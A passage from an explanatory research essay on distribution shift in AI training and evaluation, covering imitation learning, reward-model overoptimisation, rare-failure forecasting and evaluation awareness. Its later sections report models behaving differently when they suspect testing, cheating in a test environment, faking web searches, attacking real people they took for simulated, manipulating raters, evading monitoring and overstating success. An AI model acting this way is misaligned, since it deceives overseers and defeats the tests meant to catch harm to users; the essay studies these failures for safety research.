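Before training, the students solved 11.2 and 7.7 per cent of tasks. DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the best earlier method, by 3.9 and 3.6 points. With 466 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so either gain alone could be due to chance, though both favour DAgger.

These gains don't show that training on states closer to the student's own is better. On-policy distillation already used only the student's states. In the DAgger runs, the teacher took every turn in the first round, 80 per cent of them in the second and 60 per cent in each of the remaining three. The mixture may have helped because the teacher kept weak students out of hopeless situations, or because the students learned directly from the teacher's actions.

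DAgger beat supervised fine-tuning, the more relevant comparison here, by 4.4 and 6.4 points. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the teacher's in states that the student reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 with further training. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this difference if teacher-only data didn't cover some of the states the student reaches.

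But supervised fine-tuning had some disadvantages in this comparison. It used 684 successful runs by the teacher and a learning-rate schedule from an earlier project. DAgger collected 512 new runs in each of five rounds and kept those that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the tests passed. A separate test on 100 tasks matched the amount of training data. DAgger still reached 26 per cent while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20 per cent, though the learning rate could explain the gap.

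### A stronger baseline

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tested how much such details matter. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a base model as experts in different areas, then used these as teachers for another copy. They did this with four base models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. One set of teachers covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries. Another covered only tasks with many turns, including online shopping and household chores in a text simulator.

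Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation did about equally well, and neither had a consistent advantage across the models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the students recovered 98.2 and 97.9 per cent of the teachers' gains on the first set, and 99.0 and 99.3 per cent on the second. On-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as much computing time for training. It still used about 7 to 10 times as much if we count all the computing time for generating the teachers' data as part of a single run of supervised fine-tuning.

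Changing the learning rate alone shifted the validation score of supervised fine-tuning by up to 11.3 points, more than it trailed DAgger by in the software experiment. The best rates for training on teacher data were about five times as high as those for on-policy distillation, so a shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. Keeping only the teacher's successful runs improved supervised fine-tuning by about 7 points but made little difference to on-policy distillation.

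Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in percentage points, as published and after they tuned both methods and removed the teacher's failures from the supervised data.

| Task | Published lead | Lead in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Household chores in a text simulator | 34.3 | 2.8 |
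| Competition mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Much of the change in the third row came before any tuning. By default, the software trained the student only on the last message of each run. When Xie and colleagues trained it on every action, supervised fine-tuning scored 65.7 per cent, compared with the published 28.8.

On-policy distillation kept a small lead in all four repeats, so they don't rule out a real advantage. In three of them, Xie and colleagues chose settings using the same benchmarks they reported results on, which could have inflated either method's scores. Still, most of the published advantage did not depend on whose text the student learned from.

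They also prove that the student's and teacher's success rates differ by at most √(L/2), where L is the total gap between their token probabilities over an answer written by the teacher. A low enough loss on the teacher's text therefore guarantees good performance on the student's own. But L is a sum over tokens, so the bound is useful for long answers only if the average gap per token is very small. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, an average gap of 0.00002 gives L = 0.02, and the success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. An average gap of 0.001 gives L = 1 and a bound of 71 points, which guarantees very little.

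### Students that can't copy their teachers

The students in the main experiments by Xie and colleagues could in principle copy each teacher exactly, because students and teachers started from the same model. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that this ability to copy the teacher is the condition that matters. They found that students who had it matched their teachers on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning alone, and that on-policy distillation was neither better nor faster.

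They prove that teacher data can be inadequate when the student can't copy the teacher, even for a task with a single step, where errors can't compound. Suppose a teacher usually solves problems by a shortcut that is too hard for the student, and uses a longer method once in a thousand answers. If the student can learn only the longer method, about one in a thousand of the teacher's examples will show it. If the student writes its own answers, it can try the longer method as many times as needed and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to those answers.

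This works only if the teacher's probabilities favour good answers among those the student can produce. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which an answer is a point in the plane and succeeds if its height is at least 0. The teacher's answers scatter around a point 2 to the left of the origin and 2 above it. A student that must centre its answers on the vertical axis ends up 2 above the origin and succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time. Another student must centre its answers on the line where height equals horizontal position. The closest it can get to the teacher is the origin, where it succeeds half the time.

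Their experiments leave part of the argument untested. Supervised fine-tuning fell well short when the teacher was a much stronger model, but they did not run on-policy distillation with that teacher.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. Their students are compressed models whose weights, outside the input and output layers, average fewer than three bits each, so they can't reproduce the original models exactly. After training on fixed text, the students kept 82 per cent of the originals' performance on short questions but only 35 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. One student reached the length limit on 95 per cent of the problems in a sample, often because it was repeating itself. Adding on-policy distillation raised the mathematics average to 70 per cent.

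This effect is large, as both explanations predict for students that are imperfect copies and give long answers. But the added stage also rewarded correct answers, which the earlier training did not. Chen and colleagues found that continuing the earlier training for the same number of steps helped much less, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of using the student's own text. The tasks with longer answers were also harder.

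Training on a student's own text also has a weakness, because the teacher may be a poor guide to that text. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this *reversed exposure bias* in *Backtracking When It Strays*. As a student's flawed reasoning gets longer, the teacher's predictions move further from those it makes when continuing its own text. Their method goes back to the last sound step and lets the teacher continue from there, which improved results by about 3 per cent on average. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* that training can become unstable when teacher and student differ greatly. They change how the student learns from tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability, and add some of the teacher's own text. This raised a small model's average on three mathematics competitions from 46.8 to 49.9 per cent.

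An experiment by Xie and colleagues also counts against a simple rule that weaker students need their own data. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student using 8-billion-parameter teachers. On the many-turn tasks the teachers had specialised in, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3 per cent of the teachers' gains and on-policy distillation only 73.3 per cent. On other tasks, however, supervised fine-tuning lowered the student's scores by 14.8 points on average, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

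Several differences could explain why DAgger helped the software agents but the students' own text had little effect in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. The software students learned from a larger model that did not share their starting point, so they may have been unable to copy it. They also had up to 100 turns in which to make mistakes, and the supervised baseline had no learning-rate search of its own. We can't tell from the existing results how much each difference contributed.

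Researchers could test this by varying only the share of turns the student takes during data collection, from none to all. The teacher would supply the correct action for every state. Each condition would have the same number of examples, the same filter for failed runs, its own learning-rate search and several random seeds. The experiment would need to cover short and long tasks, with one student that shares the teacher's starting point and another that is much smaller. If training on the student's own states helped only on long tasks, compounding errors would be the likely cause. If it helped only the smaller student, even on short tasks, the cause would more likely be that student's inability to copy the teacher. If it helped in neither case, well-tuned training on the teacher's data would be enough for tasks like these.

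## Where must a learned reward function be accurate?

Developers who train language models on human preferences have no expert to imitate. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains a policy to earn high scores from the reward model, which serves as the objective. The comparisons usually cover answers the policy gave before this training. Because training changes the policy's answers, the reward model may be wrong about the new ones even if it was right about the old ones.

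### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, truly worth 5, 4 and 0, and a reward model scores them 5, 4 and 10. The answers make up 60, 39.9 and 0.1 per cent of the test data, so the average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If we draw pairs of different answers from those data, the reward model scores the better one higher 99.6 per cent of the time. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the third answer, which is worth 5 less than the best one.

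A much larger average error can be harmless. If the reward model scored the answers 5, 1 and 0, its average error would be 1.2, and maximising its score would still select the best answer.

Low error on the test data does limit the loss if training can't make any answer much more common than it is in that data. As in behaviour cloning, if no answer is more than C times as common under a policy as in the test data, an average error of ε on the test data becomes at most Cε on the policy's own answers. Suppose this holds for both the truly best policy and the policy that maximises the learned reward. The learned reward then underrates the first and overrates the second by at most Cε each, so the loss is at most 2Cε.

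In the example, C is 1,000 because the third answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 100 per cent. The bound is then 20, which is useless because the worst possible loss is 5. To guarantee a loss below 1, the average error would have to be below 0.0005. Most of the answers a language model could give are far rarer than one in a thousand, so the required error would be too small for any realistic test to confirm. Fluri, Lang and colleagues state this problem in the subtitle of their 2025 paper on learned reward functions, *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

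### Distances between reward functions

Some researchers compare a learned reward function with the true one directly, without training a policy. This is hard partly because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which works roughly like paying a climber for every metre gained and charging the same amount for every metre lost.

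Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that neither kind of change affects. EPIC first subtracts averages from each reward function to cancel any shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a set of transitions (steps from one state to another through some action). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

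The transitions come from a *coverage distribution* that the developer chooses. In the three-answer example, using the test data gives a correlation of 0.81 and a distance of 0.31. Weighting the three answers equally gives a correlation of −0.94 and a distance of 0.99, so the same two reward functions look nearly opposite.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward function is at most proportional to the EPIC distance times a factor K, which plays the same role as C. Under either reward function's best policy, each transition is at most K times as common as in the coverage distribution. In the example, K is 1,000 for the test data and 3 for equal weights. The best policies are often too hard to find in advance, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, for instance from an agent that acts at random. That advice is harder to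 follow for text, because random words almost never form a plausible answer.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define distances between reward functions that depend on how the environment responds to actions. The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in that environment the same way. In the simplest versions, every possible transition counts equally, however rare it is in the test data. The worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the distance. They prove that EPIC guarantees neither bound. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

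Both methods need the true reward function or a good substitute, which developers lack when they turn to human comparisons. STARC distances can also be hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent reward functions had an estimated distance of about 0.9, although the estimates still ranked four alternatives in the expected order.

### A penalty for straying

Developers usually try to keep a policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on by penalising the policy's *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The table shows what happens in the example if the test data came from the starting policy and training maximises the learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence.

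| Penalty λ | Share of third answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.8% | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| 1 | 16.6% | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 9.85 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

A penalty of about 2.5 is best, but it gains less than 0.06 of the 0.40 possible with a perfect reward model, because it discourages moving towards the best answer as well as the worst. A developer who sees only the learned reward also can't tell that a weaker penalty would give worse results.

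The penalty is a weak defence against rare errors because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Always giving the third answer has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If that answer were ten times rarer, the average error on the test data would be ten times lower, but the divergence would rise only to 9.2.

### Overoptimisation

Researchers call the eventual fall in true reward *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters because human judges would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the gold model rose and then fell.

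They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

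*Direct alignment* methods train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods.

The distance a policy can stray grows only slowly with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is now the KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by at most about 41 per cent. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments. Their theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about the answers' quality, so it doesn't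 cover comparisons collected from a partly trained policy.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with better and worse answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness for selecting answers. Each of 113 reward models picked the answer it rated highest from 16 written by the same language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the picked answers performed on the tasks.

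The benchmark was much less informative about PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in runs with 17 reward models. It roughly identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

The bound from the three-answer example suggests one reason for the contrast. Best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as common, so it can't raise the average error more than 16-fold, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the example, best-of-16 would pick the third answer 1.6 per cent of the time.

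Other work also finds that a reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts the results of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark scores. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, although the measured reward rose steadily in both cases.

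An obvious remedy is to test the reward model on the policy's own answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and from a public dataset. The model trained only on public answers ranked 76 per cent of public pairs correctly but only 59 per cent of the policy's own. The model trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63 and 66 per cent correctly, respectively. Reward models that did well on public answers but poorly on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

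But even perfect accuracy on the policy's own answers did not guarantee fast improvement. Razin and colleagues built a reward function that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores, and the policy improved slowly because it had little to learn from. A measure combining accuracy with the spread of scores across the policy's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on those answers alone. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to give nearly equal scores. In another experiment, the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

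Newer benchmarks are designed to predict downstream performance better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by how much they would harm training, since some are harmless or even helpful. This usually predicts the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's preferences, reports a much higher correlation with downstream performance than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO.

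### Refreshing the comparisons

A developer can also collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. DAgger similarly collects expert labels for states the learner has reached. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that, if α and β stay the same, covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gold score. The second round would then add 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

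Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model as the judge. The gap between learned and gold rewards narrowed, but most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest round's comparisons still did much better than stopping after one round, so the benefit did not come just from having more data. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was safer, because policies that had overoptimised were hard to repair.

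New comparisons cost money, so in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use importance weighting to adapt existing ones to the current policy. In their main test, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 74 per cent of the time, up from 63 per cent with PPO. But to keep the estimates stable, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of a million to 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. Adding one round of reweighting brought it only to 68.6, so most of the gain to that point came from changing the penalty. A further round raised the win rate to 71.7 per cent.

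*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model during training using the policy's internal states. In one of its examples of failure, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies.

### Which answers to test on

The evidence favours judging a reward function on the answers that policies give while training on it. These answers form an induced distribution, which changes as the policy changes, so a developer has to repeat the test as training proceeds.

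A test of the reward function has to include not only the policy's current answers but also alternatives the policy could turn to and good answers it doesn't yet give. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward function that ranks A first, C second and B third. An agent trained on it goes to A, so testing its behaviour reveals no error. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

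It is uncertain how well this works with human judges, because most of these experiments used a gold reward model instead. Gao and colleagues note that this setup omits cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Fresh human comparisons would repeat that mistake, and they could also reward a policy for manipulating its raters, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

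It is also unclear how many rounds a large model would need, since the policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiments had only 410 million parameters. Aouad and colleagues' formula describes how the useful KL divergence grows with the number of comparisons. The useful divergence for a new task also depends on how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others, which a developer would have to test.

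## Can a test stand in for deployment?

A developer can keep testing a reward model as training changes the policy's answers, but nobody can test a system on its deployment cases before people start using it. Judging a system on the deployment distribution before release therefore requires a stand-in, usually a set of test prompts. This set may be too small to reveal rare failures, the system may detect that it is being tested, or developers may train their systems to do well on the test.

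### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing this (1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 0.095), while a million prompts in deployment would produce about 100 dangerous answers. The developer would have to test about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

A higher error rate also matters more when a system has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

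Repetition alone would produce much of this gap. If each answer has a 97 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, four in a row will all be right 89 per cent of the time, and 100 in a row only 5 per cent of the time. Neither figure estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, because the exam's designers chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising. But the single-try figure is more relevant to someone who asks one question, and the consistency figure to an agent that takes many steps.

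In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a dangerous one. The researchers call the chance of a dangerous answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.

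The forecast depends on how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.034 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.8 per cent. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves when prompts are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be −2 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1 for one in 100,000, giving elicitation probabilities of 13.5 and 37 per cent. A developer who tried 1,000 such prompts once each would probably see no failure. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test instead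 of using two points.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some forecasts were much further off, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

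The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers may change their prompts once they see how a model responds, and ordinary users may find new uses for it. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, while popular chatbots answer billions of prompts.

### Systems that recognise tests

A larger test doesn't help if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

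A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit looked for internal activity connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The audit found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

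A system that can distinguish tests from real use may misbehave far more often in deployment than in testing. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95 per cent of test cases and 5 per cent of real cases as tests, it will misbehave in 0.5 per cent of test cases and 9.5 per cent of real ones.

This can happen even if users' requests are identical in testing and in use, because the system may find clues in the surrounding material about whether it is being tested. Importance weighting by request can't correct the estimate, since the same request leads to different behaviour. Weighting would work if the developer could observe what the system believed and give more weight to the few test cases the system took to be real. But any indirect measure of the system's belief needs checking against behaviour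 in deployment, which the test was supposed to predict.

If a test copies a system's entire input from a real case, the system cannot tell the two apart. But its good behaviour may still depend on believing that somebody is checking. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such a system would behave well only in the deployment cases where it believes this.

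One study uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as how the answer will be graded. It examined OpenAI's o3 during training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment test cases in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of these tests were part of its training.

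Later alignment training reduced metagaming unevenly. On an impossible coding task, the rate fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

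A system that knows it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. For example, a model may recognise a test of whether it will refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly infer that the test rewards obedience.

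Other evidence is more worrying. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in one test environment, but in only 7 per cent when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and it doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added statement hinted at what the test measured.

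*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn, describes an experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing some internal features associated with suspicion of a test reduced the model's remarks about being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which a model attempted an attack on real people, and found that the model often reasoned that such targets were simulated.

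### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that OpenAI's users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts. After release, they applied the same grading to the new model's real conversations.

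A separate model classed 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4 per cent for real conversations and far below the 99 to 100 per cent for transcripts from ordinary evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions.

Most of the 60 forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The replays were most useful when behaviour changed. The rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while a test made up of prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7.

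A simpler forecast, that rates would not change from the previous model, was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays did better in 8 of 11 categories.

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the replay system and the real one.

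This method replays conversations from the previous model's deployment, so it judges a new model on its predecessor's induced distribution. To measure how much this mattered, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A new model's influence on its users therefore seems to have been a fairly small source of error here. But the successive models were similar, and a model with new abilities could attract very different uses.

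Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues gave another model the original session, a copy of the code and other records, and had it imitate the tools' responses. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

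Replay can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for the uneven sample, as importance weighting does. That wouldn't catch failures that no old conversation could trigger.

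### When developers train for the test

A published test can change the systems it measures, because developers compete for high scores. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task's weight represents its importance to society. The evaluator wants the model with the best weighted average over all tasks but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high test score and may know tasks the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how the test will work, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator scores it.

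Suppose there are two tasks, coding with a weight of 60 per cent and safety with a weight of 40 per cent. The developer can build either of these models:

| | Coding score | Safety score | Published coding test | Value to society | Expected score if the developer thinks a safety test has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95 | 40 | 95 | 73 | 78.5 |
| All-rounder | 85 | 80 | 85 | 83 | 83.5 |

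If the evaluator publishes a test that covers only coding, the developer builds the specialist. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed, published test that omits some task can fail in this way, meaning that for some tasks and weights the developer's best choice is not the best for society.

Now suppose the evaluator tests one task, drawn at random from a private list. The developer does best by maximising the expected score under their own beliefs about the list. In the example, they build the all-rounder if they think the chance of a safety test is above 20 per cent. This holds even if the evaluator has no safety test, as long as the developer doesn't know that. But random testing gives the developer no incentive to do well on a task they haven't thought of.

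Truong and colleagues also show that society's loss under this arrangement is at most 4B times the *total variation distance* between the developer's beliefs and the true weights. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of tasks. In the example, B is 40 and the distance is 0.1, so the bound is 16 points, although the actual loss is zero. Since the loss can't exceed B, the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter.

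A score from one random task is noisy. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by about k, but each test then reveals k tasks to the developer. If the evaluator keeps drawing from the same incomplete list, the developer gradually learns what is on it. For a developer who starts with accurate beliefs, the bound after t tests is 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and ten revealed per test, the bound no longer rules anything out after the fourteenth test.

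The evaluator can counteract this by adding the kinds of task that the test lacks, for instance when users report failures that the test missed. In the model, each update replaces a fraction ρ of the test with tasks of a kind newly found to be missing. The part of the bound due to the original omissions then shrinks by that fraction with each update, so with ρ = 0.1 it falls below a tenth of its initial size after 22 updates. Some misalignment can remain because the evaluator finds gaps partly by chance. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind makes memorisation harder but leaves the gaps in place.

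In simulations based on a real benchmark, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. Their argument supports keeping part of a test private, as Kelly and colleagues do by publishing only about a fifth of their prompts. But outsiders can't check a private test as easily. The theorems also depend on what developers believe about the test, which is hard to measure.

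### Sampling real use

The most direct remedy is to examine a sample of what a system does after release. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. The sampling error on each rate is only about 0.3 percentage points, but graders can misjudge sessions and the sample may not represent other users.

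Privacy limits who can use real conversations for evaluation and which conversations they see. Outside evaluators usually have no access to them. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates may not apply to those uses.

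*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat for OpenAI's models were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

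Tests on ordinary conversations from WildChat ranked 11 models from several companies almost exactly as Petri did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Petri is an Anthropic tool that creates artificial scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour. The rankings may agree because ordinary conversations reveal something general about a model's safety. Or they may agree because ordinary mistakes largely determine Petri's overall scores too, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

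Developers also can't sample real use until people are exposed to the system. A gradual release can reduce the harm. Suppose a system will have a million uses a day and fails once in 10,000. If the developer first releases it to 1 per cent of users, the chance of at least one failure within three days is 95 per cent, and the expected number is about three. A full release would cause about 300 in the same time. A gradual release helps only if somebody notices the failures and the first users resemble the rest.

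Developers can turn the failures they find into new tests. OpenAI reports in an article on long-running models that improving a model's results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that repeatedly training against the failures people catch may also favour systems that reason about what people will catch. Developers therefore still need fresh samples of real use after fixing the known failures. These samples reveal a mistake only after it has happened, which is too late if nobody can undo it.

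## Is an average enough when some mistakes cannot be undone?

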